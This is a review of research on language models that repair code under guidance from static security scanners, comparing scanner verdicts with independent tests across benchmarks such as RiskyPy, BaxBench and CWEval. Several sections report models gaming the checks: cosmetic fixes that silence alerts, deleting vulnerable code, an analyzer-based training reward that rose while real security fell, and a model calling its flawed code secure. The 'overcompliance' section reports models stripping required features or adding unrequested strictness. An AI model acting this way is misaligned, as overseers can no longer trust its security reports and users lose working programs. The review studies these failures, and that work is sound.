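In an ordinary loop, the model usually rewrites the whole program each round, and methods such as FDSP add replies for explanations and proposals. Lunghi and colleagues measured the extra output with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analyzers had flagged another model's solutions to them. FDSP used 9.8 times as many output tokens as writing the program once and raised the combined rate from 52.5% to 66.2%, as judged by a language model.

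Their own method gives the model the alert while it is still writing. An analyzer checks the program after each line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. On the same tasks, this method reached a combined rate of 64.4% using only 1.7 times as many tokens as a single draft.

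Han and colleagues intervene even earlier. Many models reason at length before they answer, and they often draft the program as they reason. In a test of six such models, between 52% and nearly 100% of the lines in the final code had appeared in a draft. Their system, SecReason, scans each statement in the draft as the model completes it and periodically traces how data moves through the code so far. When a rule matches, SecReason pauses the model, inserts a warning that names the weakness and suggests a remedy, and then lets the model continue reasoning.

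Han and colleagues tested the repairs with two models, on tasks where the models' unassisted code had been vulnerable. The share of runs that produced secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. SecReason did at least as well as repairing the finished program in every comparison and used fewer tokens.

This is stronger evidence than a fall in scanner alerts, because Han and colleagues graded the code with security and functional tests, not with the scanner that had guided the repairs. But the starting rate was low because they chose tasks that the models had failed. They also used a "corpus-calibrated" set of rules, which may have detected the flaws in these tasks more reliably than a standard set would.

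SecReason also needs access to the model's full reasoning and to the system that runs it. OpenAI and Google show outside developers only summaries of their models' reasoning, so developers who use those models can scan the code only after it is finished.

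## The sceptical case: a clean scan is not secure code

Most of the repair loops above used the same scanner's alerts to guide the model's repairs and to judge which of the repaired programs counted as secure. Sceptics argue that this exaggerates the benefit. A loop that runs until the alerts are gone accepts any change that removes them, even one that leaves the flaw in place or deletes the feature the user asked for. Grading with the same scanner can't distinguish these changes from real fixes.

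*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "oracle-reuse problem". In the FDSP experiment in the previous section, Bandit's report helped GPT-4 a great deal when Bandit graded the repairs but hardly at all when CodeQL did, which suggests that the effect can be large.

### A cosmetic repair of the image route

Suppose a scanner flags the `os.remove` line in the image-deletion route. The model could add either of these checks:

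```python
# Cosmetic repair (IMAGE_DIR is the text "/srv/app/images")
target = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(IMAGE_DIR, request.form["name"]))
if not target.startswith(IMAGE_DIR):
    abort(404)
os.remove(target)

# Correct fix (IMAGE_DIR is a resolved Path)
target = (IMAGE_DIR / request.form["name"]).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(IMAGE_DIR) or not target.is_file():
    abort(404)
os.remove(target)
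```

The first version removes the dots and then checks that the path begins with the name of the image folder. This stops the original attack, but an attacker can still delete files from any neighbouring folder whose name starts with the same characters, such as `/srv/app/images_old`.

| Name in the request | Cosmetic repair | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| `cat.png` | Deletes the image | Deletes the image |
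| `../app.db` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../images_old/cat.png` | Deletes a file outside the folder | Refuses |

A data-flow analyzer that treats normalizing a path and checking its prefix as a safeguard raises no alert on the first version, whether or not the folder name ends in a slash. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL's Python rule, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, contains a Flask example with the same mistake. It labels the example "GOOD" and calls the resulting path safe "regardless of the user input".

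An analyzer that also recognizes `is_relative_to` would accept both versions. One that doesn't would accept the cosmetic repair and flag the correct fix, so a repair loop could make the model replace the correct fix with the cosmetic one.

Scanners can detect the mistake if someone writes a rule for it. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* describes CodeQL's rule for Java. Human programmers make the mistake too. Iranmanesh and colleagues trace a case in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its developers fixed a path traversal flaw in 2016 with a check like the first one above, but didn't correct the check until 2025. An advisory from May 2026 in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes the same error in a Python library, pymdownx.snippets, where it had undone part of an earlier fix.

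Iranmanesh and colleagues tested how often a repair stops one attack but not a variation of it. They ran two AI agents on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent wrote a working exploit, the other patched the program, and the first then attacked the patched version. In 41% of runs, it found a different exploit for the same vulnerability. Even when Claude Code repaired each program in a single pass, though, its patches still blocked 78.1% of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes stop.

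### Scanners compared with human reviewers

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanner verdicts with human ones on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o had written the programs for a study by Bruni and colleagues, ten for each of 108 tasks, using the self-critique method RCI. Each task invites one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.94.

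The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep's figure was 60% and CodeQL's was 80%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' only because its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% |

Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%. The recall and precision figures imply about 63% and 68%, so the exact rates are uncertain. On either set of figures, the scanners did little better than calling every program secure, which would match the reviewers 61% of the time. The reviewers checked only for each task's target weakness, so the programs they called secure may contain other weaknesses.

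One of the programs, which resembles the cosmetic repair above, was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. GPT-4o had already criticized and revised its own draft, but the check still allowed addresses such as `https://example.com@evil.com`, which takes the browser to `evil.com` because the part before the `@` is only a user name. The model often described this code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it. When Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned "open redirect risks" or tricks with encoded characters, the model found the remaining flaws and fixed them.

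*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared CodeQL's results with labels from the tests in CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks, and found almost the same recall, 33.6%. Scanners also disagree with each other. Dai and colleagues ran three scanners on one model's solutions to 1,140 tasks. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

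### Scanner guidance under independent grading

Lunghi and colleagues tested the sceptics' argument directly. They used scanners to guide the models but other oracles to decide whether the resulting programs were secure.

They compared six strategies with a plain first draft. Self-Refine has the model criticize its own code and uses no scanner, so it served as a control. PromSec rewrites the prompt. FDSP, which they ran once with Bandit and once with Semgrep, has the model propose and try several fixes. The other two strategies warn the model while it is writing. Steering, the method described in the previous section, puts the alert in the prompt. Comment puts it in the program as a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue", and the model continues from there.

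Three models took part: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The benchmarks differ in how well a scanner's alerts fit the tasks.

| Benchmark | Python tasks | Security oracle | Alerts on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 | Live attacks | The most frequent one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model as judge | Common, because a scanner had flagged a solution to every task |

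#### How much insecurity the alerts revealed

A scanner can only guide a model to flaws that raise an alert. Lunghi and colleagues therefore began with the first drafts that worked and compared Semgrep and Bandit alerts with each benchmark's oracle.

| Working first drafts | Insecure | Recall of alerts | Precision of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% |
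| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

(The table omits Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where only 12 of its programs worked.)

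On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so even a model that repaired every flagged flaw would have left more than 94% of those programs insecure.

The precision figures mean little unless compared with the first column, which shows the share of working programs that were insecure. In one row, precision was 80%, but 81.1% of all working programs were insecure, so an alert gave no reason to suspect a program more than any other. On RiskyPy, recall was high because the scanners flagged nearly every program. Among DeepSeek's working programs, they flagged about 94% of the insecure ones and about 86% of the secure ones.

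#### Fewer alerts and no more security

For each strategy, Lunghi and colleagues calculated the share of programs that worked and had no alert from either scanner. They also calculated the combined rate, with the independent oracle judging security. The table shows how both rates changed on RiskyPy, in percentage points, for the four strategies that give the model a scanner's alerts.

| | Works, no alert | Works and is secure |
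|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-14B** | | |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | | |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +29.7 | −4.6 |
| Comment | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering | +25.1 | −4.1 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-flash** | | |
| FDSP with Bandit | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +48.4 | +9.1 |
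| Comment | +12.3 | −6.8 |
| Steering | +47.0 | +11.9 |

The share of working, alert-free programs rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but under the oracle the gain was significant in only 2, both with DeepSeek. The lack of significance is weak evidence on its own, because 73 tasks are too few to detect small gains and the judge's verdicts are noisy. However, the combined rate fell in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and noise is unlikely to explain that many declines if the strategies were generally helping.

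FDSP with Semgrep on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. In numbers of programs, the results were:

| 73 programs | First draft | After FDSP with Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alert | 54 (74.0%) | 1 (1.4%) |
| Works | 53 (72.6%) | 34 (46.6%) |
| Works, no alert | 13 (17.8%) | 34 (46.6%) |
| Works and is secure | 23 (31.5%) | 20 (27.4%) |

A study that counted working programs with no scanner alerts would have reported an increase from 13 to 34. Of those 34, 14 were still insecure. According to the judge, the number of working, secure programs fell from 23 to 20. Another 38 programs raised no alert but did not work.

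False alarms explain much of the gap between the measures. About 45% of DeepSeek's first drafts on RiskyPy worked and were secure but still triggered an alert. Clearing those alerts raises the alert-free rate without making the code safer, and each unnecessary change could break a program.

#### What happened after each alert

Lunghi and colleagues also followed individual alerts through Steering. Each time a Semgrep rule interrupted the model on a task, they compared the finished program with the first draft for that task. They assigned the first of these outcomes that applied, in this order:

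| Outcome | Meaning | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | The alert remained, or the first draft was already secure | 56.6% | 63.8% | 62.1% |
| Broke | The first draft worked, but the new program did not | 22.6% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| Already broken | The first draft did not work | 11.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Silenced | The alert disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
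| Solved | The alert disappeared and the program worked and was secure | 0.9% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The Silenced class contains the cosmetic repairs, but also some genuine ones. The oracle judges the whole program, so a proper fix to the flagged line still counts as Silenced if the program has an unrelated flaw elsewhere. The Silenced rate is therefore an upper bound on the rate of cosmetic repair, and the Solved rate is a lower bound on the rate of successful fixes.

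Cosmetic repair was thus less common than the sceptics' argument might suggest. Both Qwen models broke the program more often than they repaired it cosmetically. The risk looks larger, though, when only working programs whose alert has disappeared are counted. Where the first draft had been insecure, 28 of DeepSeek's 92 such programs were Silenced, compared with 20 of 35 and 9 of 10 for the Qwen models.

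The results also depended on the rule. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model, and only six did so ten or more times for any model. The next table shows the share of Solved cases minus the share of Broke cases for those six rules, in percentage points.

| What the rule flags | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | −6.1 | +3.0 | +28.3 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | −31.6 | −33.3 | +63.6 |
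| `pickle`, which can run code when it loads data | −50.0 | −21.4 | +41.7 |
| System commands run through a shell | −27.8 | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| Requests to addresses built at run time | (never raised) | (never raised) | −4.1 |
| A server open to outside connections | −25.9 | −15.9 | −23.1 |

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that rules with a local fix benefit most. Their main example is the XML rule, because the model only has to swap the standard parser for a safer one. This rule was the only one with a positive result for more than one model. But the gain for Qwen2.5-72B was small, with 9 cases solved and 6 broken out of 99, and DeepSeek did better on `eval` and `pickle`, which usually require larger changes. A local fix seems to matter most for weaker models.

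#### Overcompliance

The last rule in the table caused the most consistent damage. BaxBench requires the model's server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0` so that it accepts connections from other machines, which Semgrep flags as risky. The prompt in Steering told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the first draft had worked.

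Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. They say human developers who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them, which leaves the code unchanged, while models tend to act on them.

The outcome classes probably understate how often the models broke programs. A case counts as Did nothing if the first draft was already secure, even if the model then broke the program. This may be why Lunghi and colleagues recorded only 38 cases as Broke for the network rule, although the models removed the setting in 79.

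FDSP did even worse. With Bandit's alerts, it rewrote the server address so consistently that none of the Qwen models' BaxBench applications worked, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's did. The share of DeepSeek's applications that an attacker could exploit fell from 32.1% to zero because the attacks could no longer reach them. Judged only by an independent security oracle, this would have looked like a complete success.

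Models do not always remove the behaviour a scanner flags. Many RiskyPy tasks require requests to addresses built at run time, and when Semgrep flagged such requests, DeepSeek kept them in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert if it can justify the flagged behaviour from the specification.

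*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system of this kind for Java. One agent decides whether a SonarQube warning is real, and a second either repairs the code or suppresses the warning, preferably with a comment on the affected line. This could prevent overcompliance, but it creates another way for insecure code to get a clean scan. If the first agent dismisses a real flaw, the comment hides it from later scans, along with any other warning on the same line.

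#### The cost in tokens

Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as a plain first draft, FDSP with Bandit 1.9 to 9.8 times as many, and PromSec 4.7 to 24.1 times. Self-Refine used almost no extra output tokens with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B but up to 18.3 times as many as the first draft with DeepSeek. These figures exclude input tokens. Including them would widen the gap, because the iterative methods send the code back to the model with every request.

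Steering sometimes took longer even when it used fewer tokens. With DeepSeek, which writes a program in a few seconds, Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as generating a first draft, because the analyzer runs after every line. It was also slower than FDSP with Semgrep on all three benchmarks.

PromSec used extra tokens but did not significantly improve the combined rate for any model on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, only one of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 73 programs worked after PromSec rewrote the prompts.

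### Checking one scanner with another

An obvious precaution is to guide the model with one scanner and grade its code with another. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, did this on a version with 101 tasks. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B, repaired their programs using Bandit's findings. The share of programs that passed Semgrep rose from 32.7% to 79.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 34.6% to 83.2% for Seed-Coder-8B. *RiskyPy* presents this as independent confirmation of the gain, although the share of programs that worked fell by almost half for both models.

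Lunghi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, give a reason to doubt that the confirmation is independent. Bandit and Semgrep have rules for many of the same patterns, including `eval`, `pickle`, shell commands and XML parsing, and on RiskyPy their alerts rose and fell together. A change that removes one of these patterns will usually clear the alert in both scanners, whether or not the program is secure.

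A second scanner does not protect against code that no longer works, either. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested programs produced with PromSec, which is guided by the scanner Bandit. CodeQL rated 98.5% of them secure, but only 13.3% passed tests of both function and security, and 60.0% did not run correctly. The study also reports that 15.5% passed those tests and every scanner, which is impossible if only 13.3% passed the tests, but this inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap between CodeQL's ratings and the test results.

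Dai and colleagues inspected 63 cases in which PromSec turned a working but insecure program into one that raised no alerts but no longer worked. In 58 of them (92%), the model had simply removed the code that contained the vulnerability.

### The reply to the sceptics

Scanner guidance does sometimes produce safer programs, even under independent grading. On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek's combined rate from 52.5% to 64.4%. Han and colleagues also measured SecReason's gains with tests rather than a scanner.

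The DeepSeek result is weaker support for scanners than it seems. Self-Refine reached 63.5% on the same tasks without a scanner, so reviewing the code again could account for much of the improvement. The scanner mainly saved tokens, since Steering got a similar result with less than a tenth as many.

An experiment by Le and colleagues provides better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini repaired its CWEval programs over five rounds with four kinds of feedback. For each kind, they compared how much the programs improved according to that feedback with how much the combined rate changed on tests the model never saw.

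| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdicts (points) | Change on hidden tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model judging the source code | +16.0 | None |
| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

CodeQL's verdicts did not exaggerate the gain. On 119 tasks, 6.7 points is only about eight programs, so the result is far from conclusive. But it shows that a scanner's verdicts are not always inflated. The model judge was much more misleading in this experiment.

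FALCON, Le and colleagues' own system, tests code by attacking the program rather than judging its source code. A model writes attack scripts that don't state what should happen, the system runs them, and fixed rules check the outcome for signs of a successful attack. A model decides only the cases that these rules leave unclear. This feedback can miss flaws that no script attacks, but a change that merely hides a flaw from a scanner will not stop a working attack.

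The sceptics' worry is stronger for training than for a few rounds of repair, because training gives a model much more opportunity to adapt to the scanner. In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues trained a small model with a reward based on a static analyzer's verdicts and functional tests. The reward kept rising, but the share of programs that were both secure and working eventually fell.

Better rules might also help. Lunghi and colleagues used a standard rule set without tuning it, and could not use CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* defends CodeQL as a scalable and repeatable way to grade code, and supplements 29 official rules with 12 that earlier researchers wrote for particular tasks. Such rules can catch more of the flaws in a benchmark, but whoever writes them has to know what those flaws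 are.

The choice of models also limits the sceptical case. Both Qwen models are old, and DeepSeek, the most capable of the three, was the only one to benefit. Size alone did not explain the difference, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than the 14-billion-parameter one. A stronger model might make fewer harmful repairs, but Lunghi and colleagues tested none of the leading closed models.

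They also did not test coding agents, which can run a program and notice that a repair has broken it. Agents might still miss the most common case of overcompliance, a server that accepts only local connections. It still responds to an agent running on the same machine, so the mistake might become apparent only after deployment.

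## Whether the secured code still works

A change that stops an attack can also break the program. One view is that this is a minor problem that stronger models will mostly avoid. The opposing view is that many reported security gains come from programs that do less than the user asked, or nothing at all. *BaxBench* gives some support to the first view, and the study by Dai and colleagues gives some to the second, but both tested models that are now old.

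### How a fix breaks a program

Each of these changes to the image-deletion route would stop the `../app.db` attack, and each would also break something.

| Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Remove the call to `os.remove` | The route replies "Deleted", but the image is still there |
| Refuse any name that contains `..` | Nobody can delete `my..cat.png` |
| Expect an image number instead of a file name | Pages that still send a name get an error |
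| Import a path-checking library that the server doesn't have | The application never starts |

Even a standard safeguard can break working code. Flask programmers often clean file names with `secure_filename`, which turns `my cat.png` into `my_cat.png`. If the deletion route uses this function but the upload route doesn't, the deletion route will look for a file that doesn't exist.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, traced such failures case by case. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 BaxBench applications with only the task in the prompt, then again with a list of security requirements added. Six applications that worked without the requirements failed with them. Two of these failures were coding errors. One program's input check rejected every valid expression, and the other program used a hashing library that was not installed.

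The other four were stricter than the task required. One would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Another accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. The third rejected a request with an extra field, and the fourth rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.

It is debatable whether these four programs are broken. The task never stated a minimum password length, and many developers would want one. But a program that has to work with existing accounts or clients could fail in the same way outside a test.

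Strict programs are also harder to attack in a test, because the program has to accept an exploit's input before the exploit can work. Farinha could not fully assess the security of 10 of the 28 applications written with the requirements, compared with 5 of those written without them.

### BaxBench's three prompts

BaxBench has 392 tasks, which combine 28 kinds of web back end, such as a forum, a login page and an image-sharing service, with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. The model receives a formal description of the requests the application must handle and writes the whole application. Functional tests then send the application ordinary requests.

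Security experts wrote the exploits by hand. Some attack the running application from outside, for example with path traversal. Others inspect the data it leaves behind, for example by trying to crack the passwords in its database. The exploits test each kind of application for 3.3 types of weakness on average, and a program counts as secure only if all of them fail. The exploits can miss flaws, but probably not many. When the researchers ran the scanner Snyk Code on 237 working programs, it correctly flagged 7 that the exploits had not broken and missed 64 that the exploits had broken.

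The first of the three prompts doesn't mention security. The second adds a generic reminder to follow security best practices. The third names the weaknesses that the exploits will test and tells the model how to avoid them. *BaxBench* calls this "oracle" prompt unrealistic because a developer could rarely predict every weakness, but uses it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

The table shows results for models that do not reason at length before answering. The middle row for each model is the combined rate divided by the share of programs that worked.

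| | No reminder | Generic reminder | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | | | |
| Works | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Secure, among working programs | 61% | 75% | 88% |
| Works and is secure | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| **GPT-4o** | | | |
| Works | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| Secure, among working programs | 49% | 55% | 79% |
| Works and is secure | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | | | |
| Works | 40% | 39% | 39% |
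| Secure, among working programs | 48% | 54% | 72% |
| Works and is secure | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| **Average of seven models** | | | |
| Works | 34% | 31% | 29% |
| Secure, among working programs | 50% | 57% | 77% |
| Works and is secure | 17% | 18% | 22% |

(The average leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote a working program with any prompt.)

Claude's results show how much lost functionality can offset a gain in security. Naming the weaknesses raised the share of its working programs that were secure by 27 percentage points, but the share of all its programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 4 points. If 56% of its programs had still worked and 88% of those had been secure, this combined rate would have been about 49% instead of 38%. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, since the programs that broke may have been the hardest to secure.

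In this group, being a stronger model did not prevent the loss of working programs. Claude wrote the most at first and lost the most, while DeepSeek-V3 lost almost none.

The three reasoning models did better. Without a reminder, they were no safer than Claude:

| No reminder | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% |

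With the generic reminder alone, all three improved considerably, and their functionality fell much less than that of the other models. *BaxBench* shows their combined rates with the reminders only in a chart, but it gives figures for individual weaknesses. Among working programs that could have had a path traversal flaw, the share with one fell from 23% to 4% for o1, but only from 34% to 28% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's rate of cross-site scripting fell from 83% to 33%, while GPT-4o's rose from 84% to 90%. Claude was closer to the reasoning models on both flaws, with path traversal falling from 18% to 7% and cross-site scripting from 70% to 45%, but it produced fewer working programs than it had without the reminder.

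Naming a weakness did not always remove it either. Across all models, the rate of path traversal in working song-download services fell from 73% with no reminder to 8% when the prompt named the weakness. In the image-sharing service, the task closest to the image route, it fell only from 44% to 31%.

Secure programs were about 5% longer than insecure ones on average, and for a calculator the difference was 15%. An insecure calculator can pass the user's expression straight to `eval`, while a secure one needs code to check the expression first. The extra code gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

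### Newer models on the same tasks

Without a reminder, the highest combined rate in the original experiment was o3-mini's 37%. In later BaxBench results, quoted by Farinha, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning reached 56.1% without a reminder and 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark, which has been public since 2025. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) consider it inevitable that benchmarks end up in training data, which is partly why they built 40 new tasks of the same kind.

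Farinha's own run of the same model covers 28 applications in a single framework, FastAPI, and separates functionality from security.

| Claude Opus 4.5, 28 applications | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Requirements from a security manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |

Here, naming the weaknesses did not reduce the number of working programs. This is good evidence that stronger models can add protections without breaking the program, although one attempt at each of 28 tasks can't establish it. The result also varied with the setup. When the coding agent Claude Code did the work with a newer model, the same prompt led to one fewer working application out of 23 in FastAPI and six fewer out of 24 in Flask.

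The requirements came from a manual that Farinha wrote, and a program selected them to suit each task without any information about what the exploits would test. They made working programs about as secure as the oracle prompt did, but five fewer applications worked, and the combined rate hardly changed. A strong model may therefore still break programs if the security instructions cover much more than the flaws that matter for the task.

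Many of these programs may be only slightly broken. In a second experiment, on 59 short Python tasks, Farinha's requirements reduced the number of programs that passed every functional test from 25 to 20, but the share of individual tests passed fell only from 69.7% to 68.5%. The number that passed every security test, as judged by a language model, rose from 26 to 46. The number that passed every test of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, but this increase was not statistically significant.

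*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. It describes BRACE, a method that gives the model guidance on the particular risks of a task. On BaxBench, BRACE balanced security and functionality better than the methods it was compared with, but it modestly reduced functionality.

### Security gained by deleting code

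The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested four methods on more than 2,300 Python tasks. They counted a program as secure only if none of CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit raised an alert.

Of the four, only PromSec works entirely through the prompt. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model. CodeGuard+ changes how the model selects each token and adds security advice to the prompt.

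The next table shows what happened to programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had written correctly before a security method was applied. The last three rows give the results of manually inspecting the programs counted in the first row.

| | PromSec | CodeGuard+ | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs that lost their alerts but stopped working | 43% | 21% | 47% | 14% |
| Alert-free programs that stopped working | 70% | 40% | 59% | 28% |
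| *Why the flagged programs stopped working:* | | | | |
| The model removed the vulnerable code | 92% | 68% | 75% | 60% |
| The output was nonsense | 0% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| The code had nothing to do with the task | 8% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Deletion was the main cause with all four methods, especially PromSec. Nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated, appeared only with SVEN and CodeGuard+, which interfere with the model itself. Tessa and colleagues later found that the trained methods scored much worse when programs also had to work. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's programs and 54.6% of SafeCoder's as secure, but only 7.0% and 10.2% were both secure and functional.

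The second row of the table shows that many programs broke even though they had raised no alert. The methods had nothing to remove from these programs, so deleting dangerous lines can't explain the failures. The methods seem to have made the model worse at the task in general.

Results for PromSec with other models support the idea that stronger models lose less functionality. PromSec broke between 56% and 77% of the working, alert-free programs from four small open models, 31% of those from GPT-3.5 and 17% of those from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o didn't benefit overall. The share of its programs that worked fell from 60.4% to 46.2%, and the combined rate fell from 37.7% to 35.6%. Its score under Dai and colleagues' partial-credit measure was almost unchanged, which suggests that many of the failing programs still passed some of their tests.

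PromSec's loop is also unusual. A separate neural network rewrites the flagged code, and the language model turns the result into a new prompt, then writes the program again from that prompt. A feature can disappear at any of these steps. An ordinary loop shows the model its own code and the alert, so features may be deleted less often, although Lunghi and colleagues found that FDSP also broke many programs.

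### The gap in July 2026

Recent models have little trouble writing programs that work. Ilya Kabanov, of the publication The Weather Report, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 tasks from CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and SusVibes, which uses real projects. The security company Checkmarx funded the study. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Checkmarx said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

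The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, another security company, shows a similar gap for coding agents, with a top score of 84.9% for functionality and 24.0% for security.

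Most of the failures in Kabanov's test were therefore working programs with a security flaw. Fixing those flaws could raise the combined rate a lot without making any more programs work, as long as the security measures don't break programs that already work.

However, one measure he tried, asking the models to reason harder, halved the number of working solutions and did not improve security. BaxBench's results for reasoning models may mean that models trained to reason handle security instructions better, but they don't show that more reasoning always helps.

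The other measures did better:

| | Works and avoids the targeted flaw |
|---|---|
| No security measure | 24–36% |
| Model describes the likely threats before coding | 43–49% |
| The same, followed by a security review | 47–56% |

A simple reminder to follow best practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks from real projects. The gains in the table are in the combined rate, so they can't be explained by programs that did less. They don't show how many working programs the extra steps broke, because Lagonsin reports no separate functionality figures for those steps. The extra steps also used four to five times as much computation as just writing the code.

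### Running functional tests inside the loop

The most direct remedy is to run functional tests after every repair and to reject any version that fails a test the previous version passed. For the image route, a test could look like this:

```python
def test_delete(client, image_dir):
    for name in ["cat.png", "my cat.png", "my..cat.png"]:
        (image_dir / name).write_bytes(b"image")
        response = client.post("/delete", data={"name": name})
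        assert response.status_code == 200
        assert not (image_dir / name).exists()
```

This short test would catch all four broken versions described at the start of this section, and the correct fix passes it. The loop can then give the model the test's error message along with the scanner's alert.

Blyth and colleagues' loop, which used unit tests in this way, improved both functionality and security. FDSP, which chooses repairs by their scanner alerts, often left fewer programs working in Lunghi and colleagues' tests. The contrast is encouraging, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. A better experiment would run the same loop with and without functional tests, then grade both versions on tests the model had never seen. Those hidden tests would show whether the model had only fitted its program to the tests in the loop, just as it can fit its code to a scanner.

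*BaxBench* also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside OpenHands, a coding agent that can run the programs it writes. The agent wrote more working programs than the plain model, but naming the weaknesses in the prompt still reduced its share of working programs from 59.5% to 45.9%, about as large a drop as the plain model's. Being able to run the code doesn't seem to be enough to keep it working unless the agent also has suitable tests.

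A model can do much of the work of writing the tests. In the pipeline built by von Arx and colleagues, GPT-5 lists what an application must do and writes a test for each requirement. Several models then write sample applications, and GPT-5 repairs the ones that fail. During repairs, it has access to the logs but not the code of the tests, so that it doesn't adapt an application to a faulty test. It then compares results across the applications to determine whether a test or an application is at fault.

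The same pipeline later has GPT-5 fix vulnerable applications, to check that each exploit works only on the vulnerable version. The pipeline discards any fix that breaks a functional test. A complete task costs less than $4 in model fees. Von Arx and colleagues use the pipeline to build a benchmark, so their results show that a model can write usable tests, but not how much such tests improve a repair loop.

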